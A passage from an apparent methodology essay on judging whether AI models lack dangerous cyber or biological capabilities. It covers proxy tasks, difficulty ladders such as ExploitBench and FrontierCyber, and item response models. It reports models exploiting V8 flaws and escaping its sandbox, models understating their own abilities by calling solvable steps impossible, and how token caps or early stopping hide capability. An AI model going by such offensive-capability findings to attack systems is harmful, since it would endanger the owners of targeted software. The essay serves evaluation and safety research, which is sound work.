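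If the written problems are the proxy and the laboratory work is the stand-in, these results fit the ordering claim, since models help far more with the written problems than with the laboratory work. But the laboratory trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

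The trial probably understated what the models could do. As METR points out, it measured the models together with the participants' skill at using them. Of the participants with AI, 40% never uploaded an image. In the written study, models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them.

A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), found another cause in the participants' transcripts and notebooks for one laboratory task. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer, but only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The models had often given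 wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes. A newer model might therefore help novices much more, even if their laboratory skills stayed the same.

Human trials are also a poor fit for a model panel. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely between models, so their result can't be attributed to any single model. Giving each of 40 models its own group of 75 people would take 3,000 participants. METR estimates that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to validate the cheaper tests that developers can repeat on every model. The same approach seems right here, with a benign task or an undefended target supplying the panel's results and an occasional human trial checking that stand-in.

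### Reaching a task that nobody runs

The stand-in still differs from the harmful step. Researchers have proposed two ways to account for this difference without running the harmful step. One is based on how similar the tasks are, and the other on predicting how hard they are.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a task-similarity index. In the paper's example, each task gets 18 ratings for properties such as complexity, required biology knowledge and how easily others could detect it. A formula turns two tasks' ratings into a similarity score. Researchers then take pairs of tasks that they can safely run and test whether results on one predict results on the other. Before anyone extends the findings to less similar tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues want an out-of-sample R² above a threshold such as 0.25. At that threshold, the proxy accounts for a quarter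 of the variation in results that the researchers didn't use to fit the prediction.

The paper's appendix sets a different standard, a correlation of 0.25. In a simple linear prediction, R² is the square of the correlation, so this would explain only about 6% of the variation. Even the stricter threshold leaves up to three quarters unexplained. More importantly, neither figure measures the order of the tasks, and a proxy that predicts well can still be too hard. Evaluators could keep the index but test it differently, by counting exceptions among the safe pairs and checking whether they become more common as similarity falls.

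The index is still preliminary. In a worked example, Vaccaro and colleagues compare designing a way to make a harmless protein with planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. They get a similarity of 0.78 and, from that, an 88% probability that the proxy is valid. But they assumed the numbers that turn similarity into probability, and the same numbers would give a 68% probability of validity even for two tasks with no similarity. They say the details need empirical validation. Four of the 18 ratings also describe risk, such as how reversible the consequences are. A safe proxy has to differ from a harmful task on some of these, whether or not they affect how hard the task is for a model.

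Research on predicting difficulty is further along. Krsteski and Meyer used an item response model to estimate the difficulty of 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks from the results of 497 agents. They then tried to predict these difficulties without running the tasks, using predictors including the length of the task description and how uncertain small language models were about each word of a written attempt to reason through the task.

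Krsteski and Meyer report an AUC of 0.937, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. This figure describes how well their item response model fits the results they used to build it, and it involves no prediction from task descriptions. AUC is also a generous measure here. Giving every task the same difficulty still produces an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the tasks are.

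The rank correlation between predicted and estimated difficulty was 0.399 on unseen tasks from familiar benchmarks and 0.225 on benchmarks left out entirely, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. They also checked how often the predictions put two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order, which is close to the evidence needed to claim that one task is harder than another. In a comparison of fitting methods, the one used for the main results ordered about 68% of pairs correctly on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, compared with 50% for random guessing. The method would presumably do better on pairs that are far apart in difficulty, but human experts can already order those.

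Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) had earlier tried something similar in *Agent Psychometrics*, using only coding tasks. Their best predictors reached an AUC between 0.76 and 0.84 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for a baseline that ignored differences between tasks. On unseen benchmarks the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.74, and they call such predictions a coarse first estimate. On SWE-bench Verified, giving one of the predictors the reference solution as well as the problem raised its AUC from 0.755 to 0.824. Evaluators may not want to produce a reference solution for a harmful step, because they would have to write down how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

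*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses a language model to rate how much of each general ability a task demands. The researchers compare these ratings with a model's ability profile to predict whether the model will succeed, including on new benchmarks. Evaluators could rate a harmful step the same way, from a description alone. If the step demanded at least as much as the proxy on every scale, that would support the ordering claim, though the strength of the support would depend on the quality of the ratings and the choice of scales.

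For now, difficulty prediction is probably more useful for checking a proxy that models have already attempted. Krsteski and Meyer predicted that one SWE-bench Verified task would be about average in difficulty for the benchmark, but it turned out to be almost one and a half standard deviations harder. According to the OpenAI audit, the task's description lacked necessary information. If a proxy is much harder for models than its description suggests, evaluators should look for a fault in the test before concluding that the models lack the skill.

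## Building a ladder of graded tasks

The tasks on a difficulty ladder are called rungs. Evaluators can check the order of the lower rungs even if no model has yet passed the top one, because some models pass those lower rungs and others fail them. A single capture-the-flag challenge gives evaluators much less information. A speaker in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* points out that the format makes grading easy but progress hard to measure, because a model either finds the flag or doesn't.

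### Four ways to grade the rungs

Evaluators need a reason for putting one rung above another, and published cyber tests use four.

In an enabling ladder, each rung depends on the one before it. If the dependence is real, the order holds for every model, however difficult experts think each rung is.

In a second kind of ladder, the task stays the same and each higher rung gives less help. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on web applications and simulated company networks. The hardest version of the web tasks gave the system only the application's address. An easier version also identified the pages that contained flaws, and the easiest added the type of each flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 16.1% of the web tasks with the least help and 33.0% with the most. On the company networks, its success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. It is also fairly safe to assume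 that these rungs are in order of difficulty, because a model that succeeds without a hint can ignore the hint when it gets one. The results also help to show what a model lacks. For one system, knowing which pages to look at raised success by about 22 percentage points, so much of its difficulty was in finding the flaws.

The third kind grades tasks by the expertise a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks at four levels: 18 for a technical non-expert, 25 for an apprentice with roughly one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. These levels are easy to relate to a threat because risk models often specify how skilled the attacker is, but they describe difficulty for people, not for AI models.

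The fourth kind, which includes Irregular's FrontierCyber (discussed below), relies on experts to predict how hard each task will be. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* proposes a difficulty score that doesn't depend on whether the solver is a person or an AI, but the hacking contests and word puzzles described earlier suggest that a single score may not be accurate for both.

### ExploitBench, an enabling ladder

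Lee and Brumley (2026) built *ExploitBench* from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They left V8's normal defences on, gave each model a description of the flaw and the developers' fix, and asked it to build a working exploit. Sixteen automatic checks, grouped into five tiers, recorded how far the model got. Lee and Brumley tested eight public models and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public.

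Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns per run. A turn is one round of reasoning followed by one tool use. The table shows the number of flaws on which a model passed at least one of the tier's checks in any of its three runs. Each percentage is a count divided by the one above it, which estimates the model's chance of reaching the next tier. The sandbox is a barrier inside V8 that limits what an attacker can reach.

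| Tier, lowest first | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 (90%) | 27 (66%) | 23 (58%) | 5 (13%) |
| Gains some control inside the sandbox | 35 (95%) | 13 (48%) | 16 (70%) | 0 (0%) |
| Gains control beyond the sandbox | 21 (60%) | 2 (15%) | 0 (0%) | 0 |
| Takes over the program | 18 (86%) | 1 (50%) | 0 | 0 |

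Haiku 4.5 usually reaches the flawed code but rarely triggers the flaw, so it stalls almost immediately. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets inside the sandbox on 16 flaws but never escapes it. GPT-5.5 escapes on two flaws. On one of those, it takes over the program but fails the last check, which requires running code of the model's choosing.

Getting out of the sandbox is also the weakest step for Mythos Preview, which got out on 21 of the 35 flaws where it got inside (60%). Lee and Brumley put its chance of getting out at "essentially 1", but considered only those 21 flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got inside on 12 and 10 flaws and never got out, so the same step was the hardest for all five of the strongest models. We know the step is possible because Mythos Preview sometimes succeeded.

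Some of the rates come from very few cases. At 95% confidence, and treating the flaws as independent, Gemini's zero out of 16 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%, and Haiku's zero out of 5 with up to 45%. The rates for different models also cover different flaws. A weak model reaches the middle of the ladder mainly on the easier flaws, so its later rates look better than they would on the full set.

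Another weakness of an enabling ladder is that a model stuck on one rung can't attempt the next. AISI's simulated 32-step attack has the same problem. The open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long operation. Evaluators could distinguish between these causes by starting some runs partway through, with the earlier steps already done.

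### Does each tier really enable the next?

Lee and Brumley state that each tier strictly enables the one above. But their instructions told the models they could pursue a higher tier without first achieving every lower one. In one run, Mythos Preview gained some control inside the sandbox before it passed the check for triggering the flaw. Some flaws make V8 produce wrong results without crashing, and the automatic checks for triggering can miss them. A model could therefore get credit for the third tier but not the second, even though it had achieved both.

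Totals per tier can't reveal such exceptions because they don't show which flaws each model got through. Lee and Brumley published the transcripts of the public models, so anyone could count the exceptions among those models. Evaluators should avoid using the usual summary score for this count, because it gives a model all 16 marks for a flaw once the model runs its own code, including marks for checks it never passed. That is reasonable for ranking models, but it assumes the order that the evaluators are trying to test.

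An order that holds on every flaw can still fail when evaluators set a threshold across many of them. Suppose the proxy had been gaining some control inside the sandbox on at least 15 of the 41 flaws, and the stand-in for the dangerous capability had been getting out at least once. Gemini would have passed the proxy with 16 flaws, though it never got out. GPT-5.5 would have been an exception, because it got out on two flaws but would have failed the proxy with 13.

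### FrontierCyber, a ladder of predictions

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark built from real phones, databases, browsers and other systems. Irregular plants no flaws and suggests no route of attack, so nobody knows beforehand how hard a challenge is. It predicts the difficulty from properties such as the programming language, how closely others have already examined the code, the defences, and the number of steps an attack would probably need. It sorts the challenges into four bands by predicted difficulty and later compares the predictions with the models' results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the results of two OpenAI models on the same 226 challenges.

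| Predicted band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three bands, and its success rate even rose slightly as the predicted difficulty went up. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the Easy challenges than on the rest, which is the best evidence here that the predictions are at least somewhat accurate. But it also did better on Hard than on Medium.

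Chance could explain that reversal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that only seven challenges were Elite, which leaves 219 for the other three bands. Even if all 219 had been split equally between Medium and Hard, a nine-point gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors. So the results don't show that Irregular put Medium and Hard in the wrong order, but they don't confirm its order either, and an ordering claim needs that confirmation.

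A difference in the mix of tasks could also produce the reversal. Suppose a hypothetical model solves 50% of Medium software challenges and 45% of Hard ones, and 20% of Medium phone challenges and 15% of Hard ones. Medium is then easier for both types of system. But if a third of the Medium challenges and four fifths of the Hard ones are software, the model's overall scores are 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, the same as Astra's. This problem is plausible because Irregular scores phones and other devices by starting from the most similar software and applying multipliers. If the multipliers are wrong, Irregular will put many device challenges in the wrong band at once. Evaluators can check for this by comparing bands within one type of system.

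Some challenges turn out easier than expected for reasons no expert could have foreseen. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a challenge where the software's developers had published a bug fix 55 minutes before the test began. The model found the fix, worked out that the installed version still had the flaw, and succeeded. A difficulty rating made the day before would have been too high, because the fix was not yet public.

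FrontierCyber's set of challenges also changes. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (about 10%) in an earlier version and 34 of 226 (about 15%) in the later one. Irregular warns that two models are comparable only if they attempt the same version at the same time, because challenges get easier as flaws become public. That makes FrontierCyber expensive to use with a model panel, since evaluators would have to rerun the old models whenever they added a new one. Irregular also accepts that any single prediction may be wrong and judges a model by its results across the whole suite. This is a sensible way to measure progress, but a claim that a model is unable to do something often depends on where one particular task sits on the ladder.

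### How effort changes the rung a model reaches

Lee and Brumley ran their whole test a second time with automatic coaching. The software messaged a model when the model had gone fifty turns without submitting anything, had used three quarters of its turns, or stopped early. With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8.

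Gemini also fell from 40 flaws to 29 on the lowest tier, which almost every model passes. About three times as many of its runs ended early because the connection to the model failed. Evaluators learn little about how capable a model is from a very easy rung, but when a capable model fails it, they should suspect the test.

Coaching can change where a model stalls. With coaching, Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox on 27 flaws, up from 21, but took over the program on only 16, down from 18. Its weakest step had been the sandbox escape, but with coaching it was the last step, at 59%, compared with 73% for the escape. The model succeeded on partly different flaws in the two set-ups, and reached the top tier on 21 flaws across both. Evaluators who want to claim that a model lacks a capability should therefore combine its results across set-ups, since an attacker can use whichever works.

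The software around the model also affects the results. In the plain set-up, no public model ran its own code on any of the 41 flaws. When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it did so on one flaw, and the average run cost $10 instead of $51. Testing only the plain set-up would have wrongly suggested that public models couldn't reach the top of this ladder.

Lee and Brumley argue that the public models were limited by reasoning, not budget, because many of the stalled runs ended with turns left. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, give reason to doubt this. They gave two open models up to 2,000 turns on the same benchmark, and more than 90% of the runs ended because the model stopped on its own. They then made the models continue. When a model began stopping repeatedly, they had it summarize its work, recording any "impossible" step as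 merely unproven, and restarted it from that summary.

On the 21 flaws where Mythos Preview had reached the top of the ladder, the open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro went from 32.4% of the available marks to 67.0%. GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on the same flaws with coaching and 300 turns. MiMo ran its own code on five of the 21, which it had never done when left to stop by itself. Both the number of turns used and the handling of the summaries had changed. MiMo reached 53.3% when it continued with ordinary summaries, so both changes seem to have helped.

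The models' statements about what they could do were a poor guide. In roughly one in ten cases where a model declared a step impossible, it later completed that step in the same run. Progress did eventually level off. With ordinary summaries, the other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, passed an average of 1.57 new checks in turns 101 to 200 and only 0.04 in turns 501 to 600. Evaluators should look for this levelling off before they record a rung as failed.

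In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results from different years. AISI says that the cap lowers success rates and understates what the models can do. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task has to be before they start to fail. The longest task in the test takes a human expert 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and the sixth on every attempt without it.

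With the cap, models take longer to reach the top of a short ladder, which is useful for tracking a trend. But the cap can also make a model seem unable to do a task that an attacker could get it to do by exceeding the cap. Evaluators who use a capped test should rerun the failures without the cap.

### When a model reaches the top

In May 2026, Lee and Brumley concluded that public models couldn't reliably get out of the sandbox. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported ExploitBench scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, this score combines five attempts at each flaw, and Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. A perfect score shows that a model can reach the top rung, but not how much further it could go. Evaluators also can't use the ladder to compare two models that both get 100%.

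Part of Astra's score may come from memory rather than skill. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company built a second test because of such concerns about contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the answers in training. The new test has 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026, which became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

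The 100% and 39% scores measure different things, so the whole drop can't be attributed to memory. The first is a best-of-five score that gives partial marks. The second is the rate at which the model ran its own code, and since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, OpenAI must have averaged over repeated attempts. Astra may have succeeded at least once on anywhere from 8 to all 20 of the flaws. OpenAI adds in a footnote that some of the flaws may not allow an attacker to run code at all, so 100% may be out of reach. It also says there that the 300-turn limit had held GPT-5.6 Sol back, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Measuring the effect of memory would require scoring old and new flaws of similar difficulty in the same way.

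Even so, the new test leaves room above the best model, which the old one no longer did. Adding a harder test doesn't always achieve this. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI expected Zero Energy, the hardened network described earlier, to hold "for a lot longer". But Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model broke in on all 12 of its runs.

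### Spacing the rungs

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and its successor always did, so AISI learned only that the network's difficulty lies between the two models' abilities. Rungs should be close enough that a model near its limit passes some and fails others. The Rasch model gives a rough guide to spacing. With a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty gap of 1, a model with an even chance on the higher rung has a 73% chance on the lower one. That chance rises to 88% with a gap of 2 and 98% with a gap of 4, so models will rarely fail the lower rung and it will add little information.

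When rungs are close together, models often pass the higher one and fail the lower one. With a gap of 1, about 37 models will pass only the higher rung for every 100 that pass only the lower one. Evaluators can tolerate this if they use close rungs to locate a model on the ladder and rungs further apart to support claims about the order of the rungs.

Each rung also needs enough tasks, particularly near the top, where evaluators will want to draw conclusions from failures. A model that fails all seven of FrontierCyber's Elite challenges could still have a success rate of up to 35% on challenges of that kind. For a model that fails all eight of AISI's expert tasks, the upper limit would be 31%. To get the limit below 10%, evaluators would need a model to fail all of 29 tasks, or more if the tasks resemble each other.

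It helps to change only one thing from one rung to the next. For example, evaluators can keep the same target and remove a hint or switch on a defence. The mix of tasks then stays the same, and the order no longer depends on an expert judging whether a phone is a harder target than a database.

A person or model should have passed each task on the top rung, with extra help if necessary. Otherwise, evaluators can't tell a broken task from a very hard one. The most useful tasks on that rung are new and unpublished, and evaluators should have replacements ready before a model passes every task.

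### The gap above the last rung

The harmful step is still harder than the top rung of the ladder, and no model's results can measure how much harder. Evaluators have to argue for the gap by comparing what the two tasks involve. Lee and Brumley name two requirements of a real attack that ExploitBench leaves out: the attacker has to turn the exploit into something usable, and the exploit has to work when the exact version of the target is uncertain. Both make the real attack harder than the top rung, which supports the claim that a model that fails the top rung can't carry out the attack either.

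Evaluators should also list anything the top rung requires that the harmful step may not. ExploitBench requires the model to defeat a well-defended browser, but an attacker with a stolen password can avoid the browser. The ladder can therefore support a claim that a model is unable to carry out an attack only if the attack goes through the browser.

Expert opinion about the gap deserves some caution. For some of the flaws in ExploitBench, experienced researchers had expected models to stop well below the tier that Mythos Preview reached. In one case, the model succeeded by a route that Lee and another expert had discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably.

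A ladder that stops far below the harmful step has the same weakness as a proxy that is too easy. Evaluators still need a margin, because someone may later get more out of the model than they did. Stalling well below the top is therefore stronger evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability than failing only the last rung. Results on the same ladder can suggest how large the margin should be. On ExploitBench, MiMo rarely got out of the sandbox when it was left to decide when to stop. With more turns and better summaries, it took over the program on five flaws, which is two tiers higher. A model that stalls two tiers from the top of ExploitBench after an ordinary run may therefore still be able to reach the top.

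## Fitting an item response model across many models

A difficulty ladder shows where each model starts to fail, but not how far apart two rungs are in difficulty. An item response model can estimate that distance from a panel of models' passes and failures on a set of tasks. If the proxy's estimated difficulty is well below the stand-in's, that is evidence for the ordering claim, or at least for its every-level version.

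### Choosing the panel

An attempt gives the most information about a task's difficulty when the model is equally likely to pass or fail. In the simplest item response model, the information from one attempt is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of passing, so a model that passes a task 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much information as one that passes half the time. The panel needs weak models to estimate the difficulty of easy tasks, strong models for hard ones, and several models whose ability is close to the difficulty of the stand-in. Epoch AI's *Methodology* allows a model into the institute's general capability index only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%.

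The models should also come from several developers, because closely related models tend to fail on the same tasks. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 proprietary and open chat models on benchmarks of refusal and truthfulness. The open models ranged from a billion parameters to about a trillion. Running that many models on hacking tasks that take hours would cost far more.

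Evaluators have to record exactly what they tested. Epoch AI found that some people had concluded that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5 based on scores from an early checkpoint, not the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026. The software around a model also matters, so Krsteski and Meyer estimated ability separately for each agent configuration.

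Every model should get equally good elicitation, but published scores rarely meet this condition. Most benchmarks in Epoch AI's first cyber index counted a single attempt, but one set of capture-the-flag challenges counted a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, and a set of OpenAI network exercises did the same with 16 attempts. If every model gets 12 attempts at one task and one at another, the first task will look easier than it is. Giving the extra attempts to only some models will make those models look more able.

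Refusals need a separate code from wrong answers. Suppose a model would answer 80% of questions correctly but refuses 20% of them at random. Scoring the refusals as wrong gives it 64%. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of dangerous capabilities in commercial models, counted empty replies to knowledge questions as wrong. In a separate test of hazardous conversations, one model's service returned nothing in 78.6% of turns. Evaluators could treat refusals as missing results instead, but that is safe only if a model is no more likely to refuse questions it would have got wrong than questions it would have got right. Testing a version of the model without safeguards is better, because a claim that a model lacks a capability is about that version.

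### The one-parameter and two-parameter models

The simplest item response model starts from odds, which are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. Assume that a model's odds on a task equal one positive number for the model's ability divided by another for the task's difficulty. Writing these numbers as e^θ and e^δ makes the odds e^(θ − δ). A probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so

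P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

This is the Rasch model again, also called the one-parameter model because its only parameter per task is the difficulty δ. An AI model whose ability θ equals the difficulty has an even chance of passing. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) shows that, for any task, the ratio of two models' odds of passing is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). Similarly, the comparison between two tasks doesn't depend on which model attempts them. If the Rasch model is correct, a proxy with a lower δ than the stand-in is easier at every level of ability.

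To get the two-parameter model, think of a model's performance on a given run as its ability plus some luck. It passes if the total exceeds the difficulty. If luck follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with a spread of 1/α, then

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − δ)).

Here α is the task's discrimination. When luck matters little, α is large and the chance of passing climbs steeply around δ.

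The extra parameter can undermine an ordering claim, because the success curves of two tasks with different discriminations always cross. For example, the curves for a proxy with difficulty 1 and discrimination 0.5 and a stand-in with difficulty 2 and discrimination 1.5 cross where 0.5(θ − 1) = 1.5(θ − 2), at an ability of 2.5. A model of ability 3 passes the proxy 73% of the time and the stand-in 82% of the time. Despite its lower difficulty parameter, the proxy is harder than the stand-in for the strongest models, which are the ones evaluators worry about.

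Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of equal difficulty. It expects a model with an index score of 140 to get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model with a score of 150 to get 59% and 72%. WeirdML is therefore easier than ARC-AGI for the weaker model but harder for the stronger one.

The Rasch model can't reveal such a crossing because it gives every task the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested that assumption on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all of them. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark. Refusal and truthfulness differ from hacking skill, but evaluators shouldn't assume equal discrimination without checking. They can fit the two-parameter model, calculate where the curves of the proxy and stand-in cross, and limit the ordering claim to abilities on the side of that point where it holds.

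### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand, so evaluators estimate both from the same grid. They choose the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. For the Rasch model, this means adjusting each estimate until the predicted totals match the observed ones. If the current estimates predict that a model will pass 6.2 of its ten tasks and it passed 8, the software raises its estimated ability. If they predict that 20 models will pass a task and only 12 did, the software raises the task's estimated difficulty. Each change alters other predictions, so the software repeats the process until the estimates stop changing appreciably.

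The grid can have gaps because the calculation uses only the attempts that took place. Two models that attempted different tasks can still be compared if enough other results connect them. This helps when an old model is no longer available to attempt a new task.

Estimating model abilities and task difficulties together exaggerates the gaps in difficulty between tasks when a test is short. Suppose a study has only a proxy and a stand-in, and 12 models pass only the proxy while 3 pass only the stand-in. With a discrimination of 1, the ratio between these counts gives a difficulty gap of ln(12/3), or about 1.4. Joint estimation gives twice that, about 2.8, because it places the ability of each of these 15 models midway between the two difficulties, and the gap must then be twice as large to fit the same results. The exaggeration falls to roughly 11% with ten tasks and 1% with a hundred.

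Evaluators with few tasks should therefore use a method that avoids the bias. Truong and Koyejo describe the conditional method, which compares only AI models with the same total number of passes and so removes ability from the calculation. It works for the Rasch model but not for the two-parameter model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the marginal method, which averages over an assumed distribution of abilities and works for both.

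### Why the scale needs an anchor

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − δ unchanged, so the predicted chances stay the same. In the two-parameter model, doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination also leaves the predictions unchanged. Evaluators therefore can't determine from the results where zero is or how large a unit is. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of scale for a hidden trait is arbitrary.

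Evaluators have to fix the scale by convention. One option is to set the panel's average ability to zero, but then the zero moves whenever the panel changes. If a model 4 units below average is removed from a panel of 12, every remaining model's score falls by about 0.36, although no model has changed. A safety threshold written as "ability 2" would then refer to a different level of ability.

Epoch AI anchors its index to two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For a proxy test, anchoring the scale to a few tasks that stay in every version would be more natural. The difficulty of these tasks must not change. If their solutions leak into training data, new models will pass them from memory and get inflated ability estimates. A new proxy that those models fail will then look harder than it is, and its gap from the old proxy will look wider.

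### A proxy of difficulty 1 and a stand-in of difficulty 2

Suppose evaluators fit a Rasch model and find a difficulty of 1 for the proxy and 2 for the stand-in. An AI model with ability 0 passes the proxy with probability 1 / (1 + e¹), or 27%, and the stand-in with probability 1 / (1 + e²), or 12%. The proxy is easier than the stand-in, as the ordering claim requires, but an AI model with this ability still usually fails the proxy.

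But an attacker can try more than once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success at the stand-in in ten attempts is 1 − 0.88^10, or 72%. On the scale, ten attempts lower the stand-in's difficulty from 2 to about −0.6, well below the proxy's difficulty of 1. So if an evaluator gives the model one attempt at the proxy while the attacker gets ten at the real task, the proxy becomes the harder of the two.

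Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that lacks a necessary piece of knowledge will fail every time and one that has it may succeed every time. If success depended only on having that knowledge, ten attempts would be no better than one, and the chance of at least one success would stay at 12%. The true figure is probably between 12% and 72%, and evaluators can estimate it by giving each panel model repeated attempts at the stand-in.

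A model's ability would have to be surprisingly low, about −3.3, to keep its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts below 5%. Such a model passes the proxy only 1.4% of the time, so evaluators using only this proxy would need more than 200 independent failures in a row to establish that its pass rate was that low. They would need fewer attempts with easier tasks, because a model of ability −3.3 would fail most tasks of difficulty −2, and a model of ability 0 would pass most of them.

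### Local independence

Standard item response models assume that, among AI models of equal ability, success on one task is independent of success on another. This assumption is called local independence, and the earlier example of strong and weak models also relied on it. Under local independence, a failed proxy is evidence about the harmful step only because it lowers evaluators' estimate of the model's ability. If they already knew that ability exactly, the failure would give them no further information about the harmful step.

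How much a failure lowers the estimate depends on what was already known about the model. The table starts with a model whose most likely ability is 0. It gives the model's chance of passing the stand-in on one attempt, calculated at its most likely ability after each result. In the last column, the model has failed ten different proxies, all of difficulty 1.

| Uncertainty about ability beforehand | Before testing | After one failed proxy | After ten failed proxies |
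|---|---|---|---|
| Large (standard deviation 1) | 12% | 10% | 4% |
| Small (standard deviation 0.2) | 12% | 12% | 11% |

The second row applies to evaluators who have already tested an AI model on hundreds of related tasks, and there even ten failures barely change the estimate. A model of ability 0 would fail all ten only about 4% of the time, so if it does, they should check whether the item response model is wrong before becoming more confident that the AI model is safe.

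The every-model version of the ordering claim is incompatible with local independence, because it implies that an AI model that fails the proxy will also fail the harmful step, whatever its ability. If the proxy is an unavoidable part of the harmful step, failing it is stronger evidence of inability than an item response model allows, and the fitted chances of completing the step after a failure are too high. That stronger conclusion depends on the argument that the part is unavoidable, because even a perfect fit would support only the every-level version.

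### The Rosetta Stone model and Epoch's indices

The largest published efforts to put AI models and tests on one scale use whole benchmarks as the tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It used the two-parameter formula, but with a benchmark score in place of the chance of passing one task. It fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. Choosing other anchors changed the results very little.

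The capability estimates of Ho and colleagues agreed well with an outside measure, METR's estimate of how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model usually fails it. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length. This supports using a single scale for broad comparisons between models.

It is less useful for testing an ordering claim, because a benchmark's difficulty is the ability at which a model would score 50% on it. A model can score 50% by passing every task half the time, or by always passing half the tasks and always failing the rest. A benchmark's difficulty therefore doesn't show whether a particular task in it is harder than a proxy. Ho and colleagues used whole scores because results on individual questions were unavailable for many benchmarks. Evaluators who plan to test an ordering claim should keep the result of every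 attempt.

Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well. The two nearly agree in the middle but differ at the bottom, where the straight line reaches zero and the S-shaped curve never quite does. An evaluator would therefore conclude that a weak model has a small chance of succeeding at the proxy if they used the S-shaped curve, but no chance if they used the straight line. Claims that a model is unable to do something depend on this part of the curve, and the benchmark data couldn't determine its shape.

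Epoch AI has used the method to build a general index and several specialised ones. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so the cyber index adds 34. Epoch AI first fits all the benchmarks together to estimate their difficulties and slopes, then holds those estimates fixed and re-estimates each model's ability from cyber results alone. To measure uncertainty, it repeats the calculation on 2,000 randomly resampled versions of the data.

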